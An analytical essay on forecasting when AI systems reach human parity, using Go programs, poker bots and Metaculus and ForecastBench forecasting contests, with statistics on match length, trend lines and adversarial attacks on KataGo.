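This would be like the hardware-based projection in chess, where Deep Thought's builders converted speed into rating points. But in Go, the same amount of hardware gave very different results with different methods. When MoGo beat an 8-dan professional in 2008, it needed a nine-stone handicap despite running on 3,200 processor cores across 800 computers. Those cores were slower than AlphaGo's and MoGo had no graphics chips, but this was already a huge machine for a Go program. DeepMind's money was useful because neural networks could turn the hardware it bought into playing strength.

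What happened to the other programs also points to the method. Programmers began to try neural networks on Go in late 2014, and Brundage reports that a Facebook program, built by one or two people, rose by two or three dan on KGS in a few months. Zen's authors adopted the networks too. Computer-go.info lists the results:

| Date | Professional opponent | Zen's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
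| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | Zen lost |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 stones | Zen won |
| July 2016 | Cho Hye-Yeon, 9 dan | 2 stones | Zen won |
| Later in 2016 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | none | Zen lost 2–1 |

In the last match, Zen ran on one computer with two processors and four graphics chips. In March 2017 it won one of three games against the top professionals of China, Korea and Japan, again without a handicap. Zen had been stuck at a handicap of about four stones, but within about two years it could play strong professionals on even terms. It improved far faster than one stone a year, without a cluster like DeepMind's.

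Without DeepMind, Zen's developers would have lacked both the published account of how AlphaGo worked and the increase in company spending on computer Go from early 2016. DeepMind's investment therefore probably brought the win over Lee forward by a few years. The new method would have broken the trend anyway, because neural networks of this kind were already improving programs before AlphaGo appeared.

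Forecasters in 2014 could have known that a large company might take up Go, as IBM had taken up chess. Brundage reports that specialists in game AI discussed this at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo and generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress. The trend of one dan a year was based on what small teams had achieved with Monte Carlo search, and it included no estimate of how likely the size of the teams or the method was to change.

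### Amateurs who beat the strongest programs

Long before AlphaGo, people found they could beat a program far above their own level by studying it. In 1995 HandTalk, given a 13-stone handicap, won two of three games against trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave it 17 stones and won. He had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, although he may also have been playing a weaker commercial version. According to Computer-go.info, someone who plays the same program persistently can improve by nine stones or more against it.

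According to the website, this problem had mattered less since 2008. Monte Carlo programs choose moves partly at random, so a player can't count on one repeating a blunder. Experience still helped. In every match at a 2009 event in Taiwan where a human and MoGo each won at least one game, the human lost the first game and won all the rest.

In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaGo's approach and is much stronger than any human. Ordinary amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

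Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then slowly surround KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo didn't detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked with the researchers, used this strategy to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

By the Elo formula, 14 wins in 15 games would put Pelrine about 460 points above KataGo. Yet professionals who would easily beat him lose almost every game to the same program. No set of ratings can fit all these results, because a rating assumes that a player has the same strength against every opponent. AlphaGo's matches and Zen's rank measured average strength against people playing normal Go, so a crossing date estimated from such data shows when programs become stronger on average, but not when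 a program will be safe against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, added positions with surrounded rings to the program's training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested that repair and two more, which were retraining KataGo repeatedly against new attackers and building a Go program with a different type of neural network. The repairs stopped some known attacks, but a newly trained attacker beat each of the three programs in more than three-quarters of games, usually with another version of the surrounding trick.

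## Poker: two long matches and the problem of luck

A poker match must run far longer than a Go match to show who is better, because luck often decides who wins a hand. In 2015 and 2017 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had programs play tens of thousands of hands against four professionals. The humans won the first match by a margin that the university called a statistical tie. Betting sites made them favourites for the second, but they lost heavily.

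In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each get two private cards and bet in four rounds while five shared cards are dealt face up. A player wins the pot by holding the better five-card hand at the end or by betting enough to make the opponent give up. Players may bet any amount up to all their chips.

Both players make forced bets before each hand, and the larger bet is called the big blind. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), with zero meaning parity. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb and that professionals regard 50 mbb as a sizable margin.

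### How many hands a match needs

In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues had a program play a million hands against itself. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was about 13 big blinds (13,000 mbb), or 260 times the margin that professionals call sizable.

By the same square-root rule as in chess matches, the 95% interval for a win rate excludes zero once the number of hands reaches

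hands = (1.96 × 13,000 / edge)²

With that many hands, a player who really has the edge has only a 50% chance of a significant result, because luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many hands.

| True edge (mbb per hand) | Hands for an even chance | Hands for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 147 | 30,000 | 61,000 |
| 92 | 77,000 | 157,000 |
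| 50 | 260,000 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 6.5 million | 13 million |

Organisers can remove some of the luck by dealing every hand twice. Two professionals play the program in separate rooms, and the cards dealt to one are the cards the program holds against the other. In one session of a match against the University of Alberta's program Polaris, Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while his partner IJay Palansky lost $307,500 with the opposite cards (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). Together they lost $56,000, which is a much better guide to skill than either individual result.

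Duplicate dealing helps less when one partner folds a hand on which the other bets everything. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) combined duplicate dealing with another correction, and their confidence intervals shrank by only about 20%, the same reduction they would get from playing about 1.6 times as many hands.

Burch and his colleagues' method, AIVAT, removes much more of the luck. Each time a card is dealt or the program makes a random choice, AIVAT estimates what the program's position was worth before and after, and subtracts the difference from the result. The corrections average zero in the long run, so they favour neither side. In no-limit hold'em the method cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker,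 uses a version that makes 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000. The published margins for Carnegie Mellon's two matches, however, are chip counts, with only duplicate dealing to reduce luck.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

The program Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead. The big blind was 100 chips, so they won an average of 92 mbb per hand.

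The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie. Project leader Tuomas Sandholm also pointed out that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million bet during the match (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Polk replied on Twitter, "I wouldn't say that's a tie", and said the humans had the edge.

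Sandholm's second argument is irrelevant because the total bet depends on the size of the pots, and significance depends on how much the results vary from hand to hand. His first is correct only in a narrow sense. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, still called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans".

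Those two significance levels imply a standard deviation of roughly 14,500 mbb per hand, even with duplicate dealing. The 95% interval for Claudico's win rate therefore runs from about −190 to +10 mbb. This range barely includes equality, and also includes a loss almost four times what counts as a sizable margin. A lead like the professionals' was four to seven times as likely if they were 92 mbb better than if the two sides were equal. The evidence favors Polk's side of the argument, although the match did not establish by the usual standard that the humans were clearly better.

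The individual results mean even less. Li won 529,033 chips and Les lost 80,482, but luck alone could easily produce a spread that wide among four equally good players.

### What a forecaster could have projected in 2016

In 2016 computers had only one result against top professionals in the no-limit game, so no one could calculate a rate of improvement. The nearest substitute was Polaris's record against professionals in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed.

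In July 2007 Polaris lost to Phil Laak and Ali Eslami by $395 over 3,990 hands, according to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. That is about 10 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, and the university found no significant difference in skill. A year later an improved Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one. It finished the four Las Vegas sessions $100,500 ahead over 4,000 hands, or 25 mbb per hand.

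A line through these two results rises 35 mbb a year and reaches parity in the autumn of 2007. But the sessions varied so much that the standard error of that gain is about 50 mbb, so Polaris may not have improved at all. At the same rate, Claudico's deficit of 92 mbb would have closed around the end of 2017, but there was no good reason to expect that rate in no-limit hold'em, which has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in limit hold'em.

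Several people made forecasts without fitting a trend line. Les said that Claudico had made "huge" advances in the eight months since its predecessor, Tartanian7. In its announcement, the university took this to mean that a program might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Michael Bowling, the Alberta professor whose group built Polaris, told reporters it would take one to three years. Both forecasts relied partly on knowledge of how fast programs were improving, which no one could learn from the score.

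Noam Brown, who built both programs with Sandholm, recalled that poker players instead looked at the 2015 result and thought "we are really far away" from a threat (interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reports that betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the new program, Libratus, before the second match.

Those odds imply a 17% to 20% chance that Libratus would win. If Libratus had been as strong as Claudico, its chance of winning would have been about 8%, allowing for luck in both matches. The odds would have been fair if Libratus had closed about a third of Claudico's deficit in twenty months. On that assumption, the chance of a win as large as Libratus's was about one in a thousand.

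### Libratus and a line through two points

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against Kim and Les, who returned from the earlier match, and two new opponents, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The organisers had added hands to improve the chance of a statistically significant result, but playing 50% more hands narrows the confidence interval by only 18%.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as 1,766,250 chips. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports it as 147 mbb per hand, with a P value of 0.0002. These figures imply a 95% interval of about 70 to 225 mbb per hand, which meets the standard for clear superiority over the four players it faced. Libratus also finished ahead of each of them individually.

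The interval treats all the hands as independent draws from an unchanging contest, which they were not. Each evening the professionals studied Libratus together, while a supercomputer repaired up to three of the weaknesses they had found. Chou said during the match that the program was getting better every day. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that Libratus led by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands. That lead, 93 mbb per hand, was not yet statistically significant, and it was almost exactly the rate at which the professionals had beaten Claudico. Over the remaining hands Libratus won at 185 mbb per hand. Chou may have been right, but luck alone would produce a difference that large between the two parts of the match about one time in four.

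A line through the 2015 and 2017 results rises by 139 mbb a year and reaches parity at the end of 2015. Statisticians estimate the error of a trend from how far the results scatter around it, but a line through any two points fits them exactly, so this method can't estimate the error here.

Luck can be estimated separately for each match from its hands, and these estimates give a 95% range for the crossing date of March 2015 to June 2016. That range accounts only for the luck of the cards. It also assumes that programs improved steadily between the matches, but most of the gain may have come in a single step. Checking this would require a third result from between the two matches. The human baseline changed too, since Polk and Li, the biggest winners in 2015, did not play in 2017. In the second match the professionals played two hands at once, which may have affected their play.

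### Measuring programs without people

Brown and Sandholm had only one score against humans, but they could test each new version of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The basic strategy that Libratus calculated in advance lost by 8 mbb, give or take 15. When Libratus also recalculated its strategy during each hand, it won by 63, give or take 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the competition's runner-up by only 12.

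If luck affected results as much as it did in the human matches, a margin of error of 28 mbb either way would require more than 900,000 hands. Four professionals playing at the pace of the 2017 match would need about 150 days to play that many. Programs can do it without getting tired, so the developers could find out which changes helped.

Matches between programs show only which is stronger, and the Swedish chess list had shown that ratings earned only against machines can drift away from the human scale. Ganzfried wrote that his team "had no idea what to expect" from the 2015 match because Claudico had previously played only programs. Matches between poker programs may have understated their progress against people. Libratus did 239 mbb better against professionals than Claudico had. That difference was far larger than Libratus's lead over Baby Tartanian8, although Baby Tartanian8 may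 have been stronger than Claudico.

Professionals look for weaknesses that other programs never test. Claudico had stored answers to only a limited set of bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of those. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 chips, because its stored strategy was for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. Folding would have been reasonable in the smaller pot but was a serious mistake in the real one. Polk thought errors of this kind were its greatest weakness. Reading individual hands was therefore more useful to the developers than the final score.

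Exploitability measures this kind of weakness directly. It is the amount a perfect opponent who knew the program's strategy would win from it. Lisý and Bowling credit much of the progress in limit hold'em to researchers' ability to calculate it for that game. By 2015 Bowling's group had a program, Cepheus, so close to perfect play that they considered the game essentially solved.

The no-limit game is too large for anyone to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from a program, so Lisý and Bowling built a simple opponent whose winnings give a minimum. They gave it the program's strategy, and it uses each bet to update the probability of every hand the program could hold. It then chooses the best immediate action, assuming nobody will bet again.

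They tested four programs from recent competitions, including the runner-up and third-placed program of 2016, and each lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Matches among the top three had been decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. The rankings had shown which program was best, but not that an opponent could heavily exploit all of them.

Brown and Sandholm tested a fix for Claudico's problem with unexpected bets by measuring exploitability in a small version of poker, where they could calculate it exactly. A program that rounded the opponent's bets to stored sizes was exploitable by 1,465 mbb. Calculating a new answer to each unexpected bet cut this to 119 mbb. A forecaster who knew of this result would have had reason to expect a sudden improvement against professionals, which could not have been predicted from the 2015 chip count alone.

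DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, beat Lisý and Bowling's simple opponent by more than 350 mbb per hand. In November and December 2016, it beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands. The professionals were not specialists in the two-player game, as Brown and Sandholm point out, so the result did not settle how a program would do against the best specialists. The DeepStack paper appeared in January 2017, the month Libratus played.

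Exploitability alone is not enough to predict when programs will beat professionals, because no one knows how exploitable the professionals are. A program that could lose thousands of mbb to a perfect opponent may lose far less to people, who have to find its weaknesses while they play.

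## Forecasting tournaments: AI bots against professional forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Poker researchers could reduce the effect of luck by dealing more hands, but in a contest to forecast world events each question adds only one result and can take weeks or months to resolve. Metaculus, a company whose website collects people's probabilities for future events, has run contests between AI bots and ten of its best human forecasters since the third quarter of 2024. Most rounds had just under 100 questions. A line fitted to the first four scores showed the bots falling further behind. In the next two rounds, both in 2026, the bots finished almost level with the humans.

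### How Metaculus compares bots and people

In these tournaments, a bot is a program that searches for news about a question, gives the results to a large language model such as GPT-5 or Claude, and submits the model's forecast. Anyone may enter a bot, and the best earn prize money. The humans are Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

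Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the fullest description of the design. In the spring 2026 round, the bots had 297 scored questions, on subjects from Tesla's vehicle deliveries to the global temperature in March. Metaculus drew 99 of these at random for the Pros, who had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, so the bots could not copy the Pros. Developers could not train their bots on the outcomes, because nobody knew them yet.

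Metaculus then combines each side into a team, whose forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The human team is all ten Pros. The bot team is the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the match.

The head-to-head score for each question is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

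where each probability is the one that the team gave to the outcome that happened. Metaculus averages the scores over all the questions. An average of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative one means that the Pros did better.

One question in late 2024 asked whether Miami's lowest temperature that December would stay at or above Anchorage's highest. The bots gave this a 12% chance and the Pros 86%. It did, so the bots scored −197, which lowered their average over 96 questions by about two points. Another question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was $3.6 trillion, and gave a 3% chance. The Pros had the right figure and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot earned 124 points for a forecast based on the wrong value.

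Metaculus illustrates the size of an average score with an example. If the true chance is always 50%, a forecaster who picks 30% or 70% at random will average about −9 against one who always gives 50%.

### Six rounds

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in every round so far. The four rounds from the end of 2024 to spring 2026 used 96, 96, 93 and 99 questions.

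| Round | Bots in the team | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is converted from the published p-value of 0.935, which means two equally accurate teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The Pros were clearly better in three of the first four rounds, when the whole interval lay below zero. Neither side was clearly better in 2026.

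In the spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have happened less than 1% of the time. But the average score was close to zero, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The scoring formula can easily produce this pattern. Suppose the Pros give an unlikely event a 2% chance and the bots give it 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the Pros gain about 5 points. If it does, the bots gain 125. The Pros win nearly every question of this kind, but the two sides' gains cancel out if such events happen 4% of the time. The average score is the better measure of accuracy for someone who will act on the probabilities, and Metaculus chose it in advance.

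With the variation seen in spring 2026, it would take about 800 questions, or eight rounds, for the interval around an edge as small as 1.25 points to exclude equality.

### Lines through the scores

The table below shows what a forecaster would have concluded after each round from a best-fitting straight line through Metaculus's published scores, with every round dated at its midpoint. The lines are new calculations, not Metaculus's own.

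| Results used | Change in score per quarter | Date at which the line reaches parity |
|---|---|---|
| First two | +2.4 | fourth quarter of 2025 |
| First three | −3.2 | never |
| First four | −3.5 | never |
| First five | +1.4 | spring 2027 |
| All six | +1.9 | autumn 2026 |

After two rounds, the bots seemed to be about a year from parity. After four rounds, the trend line was falling by about 3.5 points a quarter, which implied a score of about −30 for spring 2026, but the bots scored −1.25.

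Like the Den-o-sen line after 2015, this one reversed because it rested on very little data. The gain between the first two rounds was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +17. The interval for the slope through four rounds is −7.8 to +0.8 points a quarter, so the data did not rule out a flat line or a slight improvement.

After the fourth round, Metaculus wrote that it could not see a trend and that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout. That value lies inside all four intervals. If the true score had never changed, the four results would still differ at least this much by chance about three times in ten.

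The bots' score of −8.9 in the second round was a large deficit, but the round was too short to confirm it, so Metaculus announced that the Pros' lead was not statistically significant. Readers may misunderstand this kind of caution. One commented that, on a quick reading, the announcement had seemed to mean that the bots were almost as good as the Pros.

A forecaster who took the organisers' advice and predicted −15 for spring 2026 would also have been wrong, but by half as much as one who trusted the line. The score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation and the bots did improve relative to the Pros. There was no comparison with Pros in the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

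Even with the spring result included, the predicted date of parity depends on how the results are weighted, a choice that forecasters may not notice. A line fitted with equal weight on all five results reaches parity in spring 2027. Giving more weight to the more precise results, mainly the one from spring 2026, moves the date to May 2026.

### What changed from round to round

The scores are hard to compare across rounds because Metaculus changed the questions, the entrants changed every time, and the human team was probably getting better. Fitting a trend line to them assumes that each round measured the same thing.

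All the questions in 2024 had yes/no answers. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. Wilson and Bash broke down the bots' score for that round and found −9.8 on yes/no questions, −8.7 on numeric questions and −37.5 on multiple-choice questions. The yes/no score was only slightly below the previous round's −8.9. Most of the apparent decline came from 24 multiple-choice questions.

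A line fitted to only the yes/no scores from the first four rounds falls by 1.1 points a quarter, about a third as fast as the line fitted to the full scores, so the new question types explain most of the downward slope. Correcting for them would still not have produced a good forecast, because the yes/no line predicts −16 for spring 2026, when the bots scored −2.5 on yes/no questions.

The change in the mix of questions also explains little of the later recovery. Multiple-choice questions made up 18% of the comparison in the second quarter of 2025 and 9% in spring 2026. If the earlier round had used the later mix, its score would have been about −19 instead of −20.

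Metaculus also changed how it picked questions for the Pros. In late 2024 it gave them questions that seemed harder and more uncertain than the rest, but by the second quarter of 2025 it was choosing at random. The head-to-head score should be fairly resistant to such changes, since both teams face the same questions, but the changes could still affect it.

The bot team had different members each round. Ten of the nineteen bot makers who answered a survey after the second quarter of 2025 had not taken part in the previous round. The number of bots grew from 55 in the first round to 96 in the fourth, 173 in spring 2026 and 274 that summer. With more bots to choose from, the best ten are likely to be stronger even if the typical bot is no better.

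Team size also mattered. Until 2025, Metaculus set the bot team's size to the number of bots that had worked best on the questions the Pros did not answer. This gave a team of nine in the first round and only one bot, pgodzinai, in the second. Its creator, the software engineer Phil Godzin, thought it had done well because it answered related questions together, which kept its probabilities consistent. Many of the yes/no questions at the time were parts of a multiple-choice question, and other bots often gave the parts probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Godzin expected to lose this advantage when Metaculus began to ask multiple-choice questions directly, because that format requires the probabilities to add up to 100%.

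In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, slightly worse than the −11.3 scored by a team of the best nine bots in the first round in 2024. Comparing those last two teams would suggest that AI had made no progress in two years.

The human baseline also improved. The ten Pros practised together for a year, and those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools. In chess, human adaptation may similarly have hidden the programs' progress from Sonas.

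Metaculus entered a simple bot based on GPT-4o in every round, which could serve as a fixed standard for the others. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggested that the other bots were improving even though their scores were not. A similar bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined less steadily, finishing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th. Metaculus considered these results weak evidence because it had changed the GPT-4o bot's prompt and news source along the way, and because ranks depend on how many new competitors enter.

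The weak evidence turned out to be correct. Unchanged bots were losing ground to newer ones, but the gap between the best bots and the Pros was not shrinking. The most likely explanation is that both the bots and the Pros were improving.

### A trend in the models

Metaculus also measured progress without a match, by running dozens of its own bots with the same prompt but different language models and plotting their accuracy against each model's release date. From this trend, Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake the Metaculus community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The community's forecast is the median of all forecasts on the site, weighted toward recent ones.

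*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's summary of its own research, explains the second date. The best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, and the models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so at that rate they would catch up in about 18 months. The summary calls this a naive linear extrapolation and gives several reasons to doubt it, including that progress might speed up or slow down and that the Pros use language models too. In a study of 991 people, an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

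The bots on the trend line were also deliberately simple. Competitors add software to the model, known as scaffolding, which may divide the research into steps, search repeatedly and combine the answers of several models. In the fall 2025 tournament, which had no Pros, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points a question. The middle of that range equals about nine months of progress in the models, at 0.9 points a month.

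Scaffolding also helps to explain why the bots caught up so quickly. One of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten in each of the first four rounds, but the best of them finished 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. Nine months of better models would add about 8 points and scaffolding another 5 to 11, for a total of 13 to 19. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. This estimate is too high, because several bots in the 2025 team already had scaffolding, but it is much closer to the actual gain than any line through the match scores.

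Scott Alexander made a similar calculation in July 2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He extended the model trend to that month and added nine months of progress to account for scaffolding, which put the best AI systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros. If the AI systems gained 0.9 points a month, they would close the five-point gap in about six months, around January 2027.

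The parity date depends on how many points scaffolding adds. Parity comes in about April 2027 if scaffolding adds 5 points, the bottom of the range Metaculus found, and in September 2026 if it adds 11. Alexander warned that the nine-month figure was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

Alexander could not check his estimate against a recent match because the latest published comparison with the Pros, a score of −20, was a year old. The spring round had finished, but Metaculus did not publish its result until September 2, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The best single bot had trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, close to the five-point gap that Alexander calculated for July, and the team of ten bots had trailed by only 1.25. His method therefore gave about the right answer for one bot, but by the measure that Metaculus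 uses, the two sides were already too close to tell apart months before he wrote.

By November, Alexander had revised his view, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He thought plain models were about six months behind the specialised systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result in July on a separate set of questions. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of being among the most accurate forecasters of world events.

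### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that people and bots enter on the same terms. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. When Alexander wrote in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, which was already under way, and a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030.

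*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20 a bot called laertes was the summer leader, with 661 points to 621 for the best human. The Cup ended on September 5 with bots in first, second and fifth place and humans in third and fourth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* names the winning developer as Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He finished ahead of four startups that together had raised more than $15 million.

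A 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.72 if the event happens, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. One outcome can't show that the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. Still, 15% looks low, because a bot had come third in the previous Cup and Alexander considered humans and bots statistically tied. Betting sites had given Libratus similar odds before it beat the poker professionals in 2017.

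Earlier Cup results for Metaculus's simple bots would not have helped predict a bot's win. Among people and bots who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, a simple bot finished 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that fall and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. These ranks did not improve steadily or suggest that a bot was about to win. The winner was one of the bots with specialised software.

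The Cup's results seem to contradict the summer comparison with the Pros. When Wilson ranked all the Pros and bots individually in that round, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Several differences between the contests can explain the apparent contradiction.

The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. With hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions, the winner is probably a good forecaster who was also lucky, as WChess was in the 1994 Harvard Cup. As more bots enter, the chance that one will be both good and lucky rises, even if no individual bot improves. By July, only two of the leading humans and two of the leading bots from the spring Cup were repeating their performance.

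Forecasters in the Cup also have to keep their forecasts up to date for months, because they earn more points the longer they stay close to the truth. In the comparison with the Pros, Metaculus scores each forecast only once, when the question closes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that its bot read election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He still regards the Cup's results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

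The ranking of individuals in the Pro comparison is biased in the other direction. Each Pro could see the other nine Pros' forecasts, while the bots could not see one another's. Combining the forecasts may therefore help the bots more than it helps the Pros, which would explain how the two teams could be level even though the four best individuals were all human.

In the individual ranking, pros held all of the top ten places in both early rounds of 2025, nine in spring 2026 and six that summer. The first two results don't show how far behind the bots were, because the count can't go above ten. A forecaster who relied on it would have seen no progress until the bots had nearly caught up. Similarly, a program that loses every game has no measurable Elo gap.

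The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Alexander generally disagrees with them but had found no decisive answer to this argument. He expected the results to settle it within two years.

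The two rounds of 2026 are too close together to show whether the bots are still gaining on the Pros. At the earlier rate of 0.9 points a month, the bots would have gained about 4 points between spring and summer. They gained 1 point, with a standard error of nearly 4, so the scores are consistent with both steady progress and a halt at the human level.

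## ForecastBench: a published date for AI parity with superforecasters

The Metaculus contests produced six scores in two years, too few for a reliable trend. The Forecasting Research Institute had more data from ForecastBench, its benchmark that scores language models on questions about future events. In October 2025 it fitted a line to the best models' scores and published a projection that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026 it announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity.

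### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute collects forecasts on 500 yes/no questions whose answers aren't known yet, so a model can't have learned them in training. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from published data series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

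The institute uses the Brier score:

score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The institute averages each forecaster's scores on dataset and market questions separately and gives the two averages equal weight.

The human score still comes from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Later models answered different questions, and a model given easy ones would look better than it was, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty.

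The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026. The market price averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. The institute can compare this margin with the margin of a model that answered other questions two years later.

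Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty by comparing forecasters who answered the same questions. Suppose an early model scored 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a later model scored 0.03 better than the early one on questions that both answered in 2025. The later model is then 0.02 behind the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. Each comparison adds error. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

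### The projected date and its revisions

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The projection extended a line fitted to the best models' scores, which were improving by 0.016 a year. The post compared this date with two recent guesses made on a podcast. The statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had expected one to two.

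Dividing the gap of 0.020 by the rate of 0.016 a year gives 1.25 years. Counted from February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, that gives a different date, May 2026.

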